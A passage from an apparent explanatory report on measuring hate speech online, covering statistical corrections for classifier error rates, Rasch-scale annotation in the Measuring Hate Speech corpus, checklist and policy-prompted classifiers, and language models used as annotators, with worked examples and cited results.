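In the example with 7,000 offensive posts, the classifier wrongly flags 442 of the 99,300 non-hateful posts, or 0.445%. It flags 0.869% of all posts, so the estimate is (0.00869 − 0.00445)/(0.61 − 0.00445), or 0.7%. This matches the true rate exactly because the example assumes that both error rates are known.

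#### Too few human labels

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates matter when hate speech is rare. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about seven hateful posts and four or five false alarms. Even if researchers knew that recall was 0.61, the corrected prevalence would be 1.1% if they found two false alarms in the sample and 0.27% if they found seven. If they found nine or more, which would happen about 4% of the time, it would be negative.

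Feng and colleagues work out when the correction is better than using the human labels alone. The classifier has to be good enough for its many extra labels to outweigh the uncertainty about its errors. The classifier in the example is not good enough, because even with unlimited machine labels, the corrected estimate would have a standard error about 1.5 times that of a simple count of the hateful posts in the human-labelled sample.

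Other methods use the same labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference starts with the classifier's count and adjusts it by the average difference between human and machine labels in the small sample. Maximum likelihood finds the prevalence, recall and false-positive rate that together best fit all the labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) add limits that keep recall and the false-positive rate within plausible ranges calculated from the human labels. The limits make the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but they bias it if they are wrong. In their tests on language model evaluation, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not divide the data into groups.

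Choosing which posts people label can help more. Researchers can group the posts by classifier score, label a random sample from each group, and weight each group's results by its size. In the example, they could use two groups, flagged and unflagged, and take about 8% of their sample from the flagged posts, which are less than 1% of the total. They would then need fewer than half as many labels as with a simple random sample to get the same accuracy. They would still need to label some unflagged posts, because those contain 273 of the 700 hateful ones.

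#### When the error rates change

A correction also fails if researchers apply old error rates to new data. Suppose they estimate a false-positive rate of 0.445% in the first month, and offensive posts then double while hate speech stays at 0.7% of posts. The share of posts the classifier flags rises by 39%, to 1.21%, but the corrected estimate of prevalence rises by 81%, to 1.27%.

In this example, the classifier still flags 5% of offensive posts and 0.1% of neutral ones, but its overall false-positive rate has risen to 0.79% because offensive posts now make up a larger share of non-hateful posts. Researchers could avoid the error by labelling a new sample each month, or by estimating the amount of offensive language separately and using the formula with three classes. They would also need new labels after any retraining of the classifier.

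A related problem is that a classifier may make more errors on some texts than on others. Shen and colleagues divide the texts by the classifier's confidence and estimate error rates for each group. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative they tested. For hate speech, separating posts with and without profanity might also help, but each group needs enough human labels.

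#### What human labels cannot correct

The posts that people label have to be sampled from the same set of posts that is being counted. Labelling posts that contain slurs can show how many of those posts are hateful, as it did for Hickey and colleagues, but it can't show how much politely worded hate speech the search missed.

These methods also assume that the human labels are correct. If annotators wrongly marked 0.2% of non-hateful posts as hateful, they would add about 199 posts to the true 700. Having several people check every post labelled hateful would remove many of these mistakes, but would not find hateful posts that everyone had overlooked. The result of a statistical correction also depends on how the annotators define hate. For the German tweets, the figure being estimated would be 1.0% if they counted attacks on political groups, and about 0.34% if they did not.

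## Measuring hate as a scale or a checklist

Counts of hate speech usually rely on yes-or-no labels. Such a label puts a post that calls Catholics greedy in the same class as one that calls for killing them, and it doesn't record what the annotator objected to. Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by asking annotators several narrower questions about each post. They can then combine the answers into a score or use them as a checklist.

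### Ten questions about each comment

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, treat hatefulness as a matter of degree. Their scale has eight levels: supportive speech, counterspeech, neutral speech, bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. To build the Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) collection, they gathered 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and paid 11,143 American crowd workers to answer ten questions about each comment they were given. Paschalides and colleagues tested classifiers on MHS using only the answers to the last question.

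Annotators first chose which kinds of group a comment was about, such as a religion or a gender. They then answered ten questions, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) reprint in *Rating the Raters*. The first asked about the comment's sentiment. The next seven asked whether the comment was respectful, insulting or humiliating towards the group, whether it presented the group as inferior or dehumanised it, and whether it called for violence or mass killing. The last two asked whether it attacked or defended the group and whether it was hate speech.

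Eight of the ten questions refer back to the group. A complaint about "no f\*\*\*ing train" could get the worst rating for sentiment, but it mentions no group that an annotator could rate as insulted or dehumanised.

### From answers to a score

Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers with a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing for exams that several examiners mark. It separates how good an exam script is from how strictly the examiner marked it. For hate speech, the model is:

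log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

P(k) is the probability that annotator j gives comment n the rating k on question i, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next lower rating. Higher ratings always mean more hateful. The other symbols are:

- θₙ, the hatefulness of comment n, which is the score the researchers want.
- δᵢ, the difficulty of question i. Few comments call for mass killing, so that question has a high difficulty.
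- αⱼ, the severity of annotator j.
- τₖ, the difficulty of the step from rating k − 1 to rating k.

A "severe" annotator rarely gives highly hateful ratings, just as a severe examiner rarely gives high marks. A moderator might expect the term to mean the opposite.

Suppose the polite post telling Catholics to leave the country has a hatefulness of 1. Two annotators rate it 0, 1 or 2 on a question with a difficulty of 0.5 and step difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5. One annotator is lenient (α = −1) and the other is severe (α = 1):

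| | Lenient annotator | Severe annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of rating 1 over 0 | 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 | 1 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Log-odds of rating 2 over 1 | 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1 |
| Probability of rating 0 | 4% | 42% |
| Probability of rating 1 | 26% | 42% |
| Probability of rating 2 | 71% | 16% |

For the lenient annotator, rating 1 is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as rating 0, and rating 2 is e (about 2.7) times as likely as rating 1. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, these ratios determine each of them.

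In practice, researchers know the ratings and have to estimate the hatefulness from them. From a middle rating alone, the best estimate would be −0.5 if the lenient annotator gave it and 1.5 if the severe annotator did. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* classifies scores above 0.5 as roughly hate speech, those below −1 as counterspeech or supportive speech, and those in between as neutral or ambiguous. The same rating could therefore point to a neutral comment or a hateful one, depending on who gave it. Real scores combine ten answers from each of several annotators.

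This works only if the annotators' comments overlap. Otherwise, an annotator who gave many high ratings might be lenient or might just have received hateful comments. Each annotator therefore rated 20 ordinary comments, shared with others in different combinations, and 6 from a common reference set.

The model also describes each annotator's severity with a single number, which works poorly when an annotator's strictness depends on the comment. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, cite their own finding that people were more likely to see hate in comments about groups they belonged to. Other annotators are strict about swearing but tolerant of racism.

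### Fit and prediction

In a Rasch analysis, researchers treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with the questions or the annotators, not as a reason to change the model. Sachdeva and colleagues measured how erratic each annotator's answers were with a statistic whose expected value is 1, and excluded annotators outside the range 0.37 to 1.9. They also excluded people who had finished too quickly or failed to identify obvious target groups, among other reasons. This removed about a quarter of the annotators, leaving 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. Some of those removed had probably clicked at random, but this kind of filter could also remove people with sincere but unusual views.

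Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the scores, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. They point out that the scores can still be biased, because annotators can agree on a biased judgement.

Agreement on individual answers was much lower. Sachdeva and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for every question, with the highest for the overall hate speech question. Splitting hate speech into parts therefore did not make it easier for annotators to agree. Annotators also used the five possible answers inconsistently on the severe questions (dehumanisation, violence and genocide), so the team reduced these to two answers each, which raised agreement.

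A text classifier can predict the score fairly well. Kennedy and colleagues trained a RoBERTa network whose predictions correlated with it at 0.84, compared with 0.66 for Perspective's toxicity score and 0.42 for its identity attack score, though RoBERTa had the advantage of training on the same collection. Predicting the ten answers and then combining them was barely more accurate than predicting the score directly (0.843 versus 0.839), so the main benefit of the extra step is letting moderators see which answers produced a high score.

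These tests show that the score can be predicted from text, but not that comments with higher scores do more harm or more often precede violence.

### Does hatefulness lie on one line?

A single score assumes that support, insult, dehumanisation and calls for genocide differ in degree along one dimension. The answers to all ten questions correlate positively with each other, which supports this assumption, but the correlations range from 0.31 to 0.93. The questions on violence and genocide are the most closely correlated pair, and Sachdeva and colleagues found that these two were only weakly related to the others.

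They take this as a good sign because questions far apart on the scale should be less closely related, but this is only partly convincing. Rare answers do lower ordinary correlations, but the 0.31 to 0.93 range comes from a type of correlation that already allows for rarity. If every question measured the same thing equally well, as the Rasch model assumes, the range should be narrower. Calls for violence may partly form a separate dimension.

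Under the formula, when the same annotators rate two comments, the scores depend only on each comment's total points, not on which questions the points came from. After the team merged some answers, a comment could get at most 21 points from each annotator. Sentiment, respect, insult and humiliation account for 13 of these, while dehumanisation, violence and genocide account for one each. A call for mass killing will usually score highly on the other questions too, but a politely worded one might not, so the score may still underrate polite hatred.

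Supportive comments can also be hard to place on the scale. A comment can defend Muslims by insulting Christians, but annotators give one set of answers about all the groups they identified.

Sang and Stanton (2021) studied the dimensions of hate speech directly, but their evidence is weaker than their results suggest. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, they asked 170 people to respond to 39 statements about social media posts. Factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, produced five dimensions, including violence, fear of a group and groundless accusation. But participants saw only two posts, one hateful and one neutral, so the study mainly shows how people's reactions to those posts varied. Three of the correlations between dimensions were also above 0.75, so a study with more posts might find fewer dimensions.

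Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the ten questions about 5,990 comments. A scale built from the models' answers ranked the comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.92), but the severe questions were much further apart on the models' scale. When asked whether one comment called for violence against disabled people, which it did, about 88% of both humans and models answered yes. But 75% of the humans also answered that it called for mass killing, compared with 11% of the models. People may answer the severe questions partly according to how much they dislike a comment. If so, some of the evidence for a single scale comes from the annotators' reactions rather than from the comments.

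A single scale seems a reasonable approximation for ranking comments from mild to extreme, but the separate checklist answers are more useful for working out why a comment is hateful.

### A checklist for hate speech

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, keep the answers separate. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, each in its own prompt so that one answer cannot influence another. No prompt asks whether the text is hate speech. The table gives the answers that a careful reader might give for three invented posts:

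| Question | "Still no f\*\*\*ing train" | Polite post telling Catholics to leave | "My neighbour shouted that Catholics should get the f\*\*\* out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a protected group? | No | Yes | Yes, in the quoted words |
| Derogatory or hostile towards it? | No | Unclear | Yes, in the quoted words |
| Contains a slur? | No | No | No |
| Dehumanises or vilifies? | No | No | No |
| Blames the group for problems? | No | No | No |
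| Advocates discrimination or exclusion? | No | Yes | Yes, in the quoted words |
| Threatens or wishes harm? | No | No | No |
| Incites or endorses violence? | No | No | No |
| Does the writer endorse the message? | No | Yes | No |
| Would group members feel attacked? | No | Yes | Probably not |

A decision tree, which works like a flow chart, then turns the ten answers into a classification. For example, it might check whether there is a protected target, then whether the text advocates exclusion, and then whether the writer endorses it. This path would flag only the second post. Girón and colleagues have the tree learn its rules from a labelled dataset instead of writing them by hand, because datasets define hate speech differently.

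None of the ten questions is about profanity, so the tree can't learn to treat swear words as a sign of hate. The language model can still make that mistake when it answers a question about hostility.

#### Results on unfamiliar datasets

The team compared the checklist with asking the same model directly whether a text was hate speech, and with fine-tuning, which means training the model itself on labelled examples. The table shows AUC, which measures how well a system ranks hateful texts above others, for one of the larger models, Mistral 24B. The tree and the fine-tuned model both learned from MHS and had seen none of these four datasets:

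| Test dataset | Direct question | Checklist | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.625 | 0.811 | 0.844 |
| Stormfront | 0.815 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| ETHOS | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| HateCheck | 0.877 | 0.945 | 0.965 |

Across eight models and five datasets, the checklist beat the direct question in 37 of 40 comparisons. The gains were usually largest on HateXplain, where many posts are offensive without being hateful, so the checklist may especially help separate offensive posts from hateful ones.

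But the comparison changed several things at once. The checklist prompts included explanations and examples, and the tree was trained on thousands of labels, while the direct prompt had neither. A fairer comparison would have added a definition and examples to the direct question and used labelled data to set a threshold for its answers.

Fine-tuning was usually better still. Girón and colleagues trained each of the eight models on three datasets in turn, and fine-tuning had the higher average AUC on unfamiliar data in 16 of the 24 cases. They emphasise that the checklist kept more of its original performance on new data, but this is partly because it started from a lower level. With Mistral 24B, its AUC on MHS itself was 0.842, compared with 0.912 for fine-tuning. The checklist's clearest advantage is that a moderator can inspect its answers and see which one led to a removal.

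### Classifiers that read a written policy

A guard model or general language model can instead read a whole policy when it classifies text. This suits measurement because anyone can read the definition, and a researcher can change one clause and count again. But a visible definition is useful only if the model follows it, and including definitions in prompts has had mixed effects on accuracy.

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. The models were given the same definition of antisemitism that the annotators had used, from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA). Adding the IHRA's list of examples to its short definition did not reliably improve the results. A prompt that led the models through five steps worked better. Llama 3.1 70B had the best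 result, an F1 of 0.66, using a majority vote over 30 runs per tweet.

In one of the five steps, the model had to compare the tweet with the definition. When Patel and colleagues removed that step, most models seemed to do slightly better. The useful steps covered sarcasm and quotation, whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and the writer's attitude to Jewish people. Good results from a policy prompt are therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy. The models still flagged quotations, news reports and posts with offensive terms, as well as a misspelling of "likes" that happened to be a slur.

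The same study shows how much the results depend on the person who writes the prompt. One IHRA example covers claims that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour, and critics object that it restricts political speech. If the prompt includes this example, the system could label a political claim as antisemitic in every post it judges. With an older classifier, the choice of whether to include it is hidden in the training labels. A prompt makes that choice easier to see and argue about, but also lets one employee change it in a minute.

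Training can still teach a model what a short prompt does not. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 36 English datasets. It averaged 70.3 across 17 tasks, compared with 55.3 for a prompted GPT-5 mini, and scored 69.5 against 40.8 on HateXplain's labels. The small model had trained on other examples from the test datasets, while GPT-5 mini had to infer how each set of annotators used a label. The gap therefore shows the value of learning a dataset's conventions, whether or not those conventions are good.

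### Language models as annotators

A language model that can answer questions about hate speech might also replace the people who label training data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on German TikTok comments about immigration. Human and machine annotators first decided whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes.

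Six people labelled 5,000 comments for $416. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, plus $6 for an earlier step that selected comments on the topic. In tests, small classifiers trained on all the GPT labels matched the majority view of human annotators better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, partly because there were more GPT labels. Most of the human training labels also came from a single annotator, so they were probably noisier than the majority labels used for testing.

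Asking two questions instead of one made a difference for both human annotators and GPT-5.2. Human agreement was only 0.175 (Fleiss' kappa) in a pilot with one general question, and 0.43 to 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha) with two questions. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the comments anti-immigrant when it answered one general question and 21.8% when it answered two, and it had an advantage over people only with the two-question labels.

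Hakimi and colleagues note that GPT-5.2's figure of 21.8% is close to the 21.7% of test comments that people labelled anti-immigrant. But the team had deliberately included extra likely positives in the human sample, so in an ordinary sample people would probably have labelled fewer comments anti-immigrant than GPT-5.2 did. Other versions of the machine labelling went further and flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, which can criticise policy without expressing hostility to people.

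The Rasch model can measure such tendencies. When Sachdeva and Boudol placed their nine models on the human scale, all nine gave hateful ratings more readily than the median person. Among them, GPT-OSS 120B had about 1.8 times the odds of GPT-5.4 of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings for the same comment and question. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be closer to people.

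A single correction for severity would not remove all the differences between the models and people. The models used the overall "hate speech" label more freely than their other answers predicted, but were stricter than people about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models label a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a group, which would be another way of confusing offence with hate. All nine models were also more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human scale predicted. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the answers of the four least capable models.

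Current models can therefore do much of the labelling when the questions are narrow, but someone still has to check their labels against human ones. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for that check. On the violence question, the nine models agreed well (alpha 0.76) even though their use of the five possible answers followed no sensible order.

### What should replace Perspective?

Hartmann and colleagues set out five technical requirements for a tool that could succeed Perspective:

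| Requirement | What the tool should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and keep a fixed version that others can cite |
| Validity | State which construct it measures, under what conditions, and where the construct stops applying |
| Contextuality | Accept information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages, and report when it is missing |
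| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Multilinguality | Report tested performance separately for each language |

They conclude that no available classifier meets the first two requirements together. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's construct and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has fixed categories, and its underlying model may change because users call it by a name that always points to the latest version. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a policy as a prompt, but researchers rarely keep careful records of prompt versions.

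Hartmann and colleagues credit these two guard models with progress on context. This seems generous, because a policy defines what counts as a violation but doesn't identify who is speaking or what came before. The obstacle to reproducibility looks fairly easy to remove, since others can rerun the measurement if a researcher saves the model's weights and publishes the exact prompt and settings. It is harder to show that the measurement captures the stated construct.

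MHS comes closer to meeting the validity requirement, since it describes each level of the scale and includes the individual answers. But its comments are in English, and annotators saw them without the surrounding conversation. Its score also conflicts with the uncertainty requirement. The Rasch model adjusts for differences in annotators' severity to produce a single number, while Hartmann and colleagues want a score that shows how divided people are. Publishing the spread of answers beside the score would satisfy both aims.

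A tool that uses the speaker's identity as context must collect personal data, often about the people most exposed to abuse. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and also identify funding as a constraint, but they do not estimate what a successor would cost.

### Costs and remaining errors

If all 11,143 MHS annotators received $7, the payments came to about $78,000, or nearly $2 for each comment that passed the quality checks. The checklist needs ten model answers per text, which took Mistral 24B 1.24 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, a platform with a million posts a day would need about 14 such cards running constantly.

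| Approach | Main cost | Confusion it reduces | Confusion that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch scale | Several annotators answering ten questions per comment | Mild with extreme hostility; a lenient annotator with a hateful comment | Rude wording with serious hatred, because questions about tone supply most of the points |
| Checklist | Ten model answers per text, and labels for the tree | Untargeted insults with attacks on groups; quoting with endorsing | Any confusion in the model's own answers |
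| Written policy | Writing and testing the policy, and one or more model answers per text | One platform's definition with another's | Offensive words with a breach of the policy |
| Machine-labelled training data | About $34 for 25,974 comments, and a human test set | Policy criticism with hostility, if the questions separate them | The labelling model's biases, repeated in every label |

The questions about a protected target and the writer's endorsement help most directly to separate offensive posts from hateful ones, and they fit as easily in a policy prompt or an annotation form as in a checklist. The scale is worth the extra effort mainly for researchers who need to compare degrees of hatefulness.

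These studies tested their systems on datasets where hate was much more common than in ordinary posts, so on a real platform a smaller share of the posts the systems flag would be hateful.
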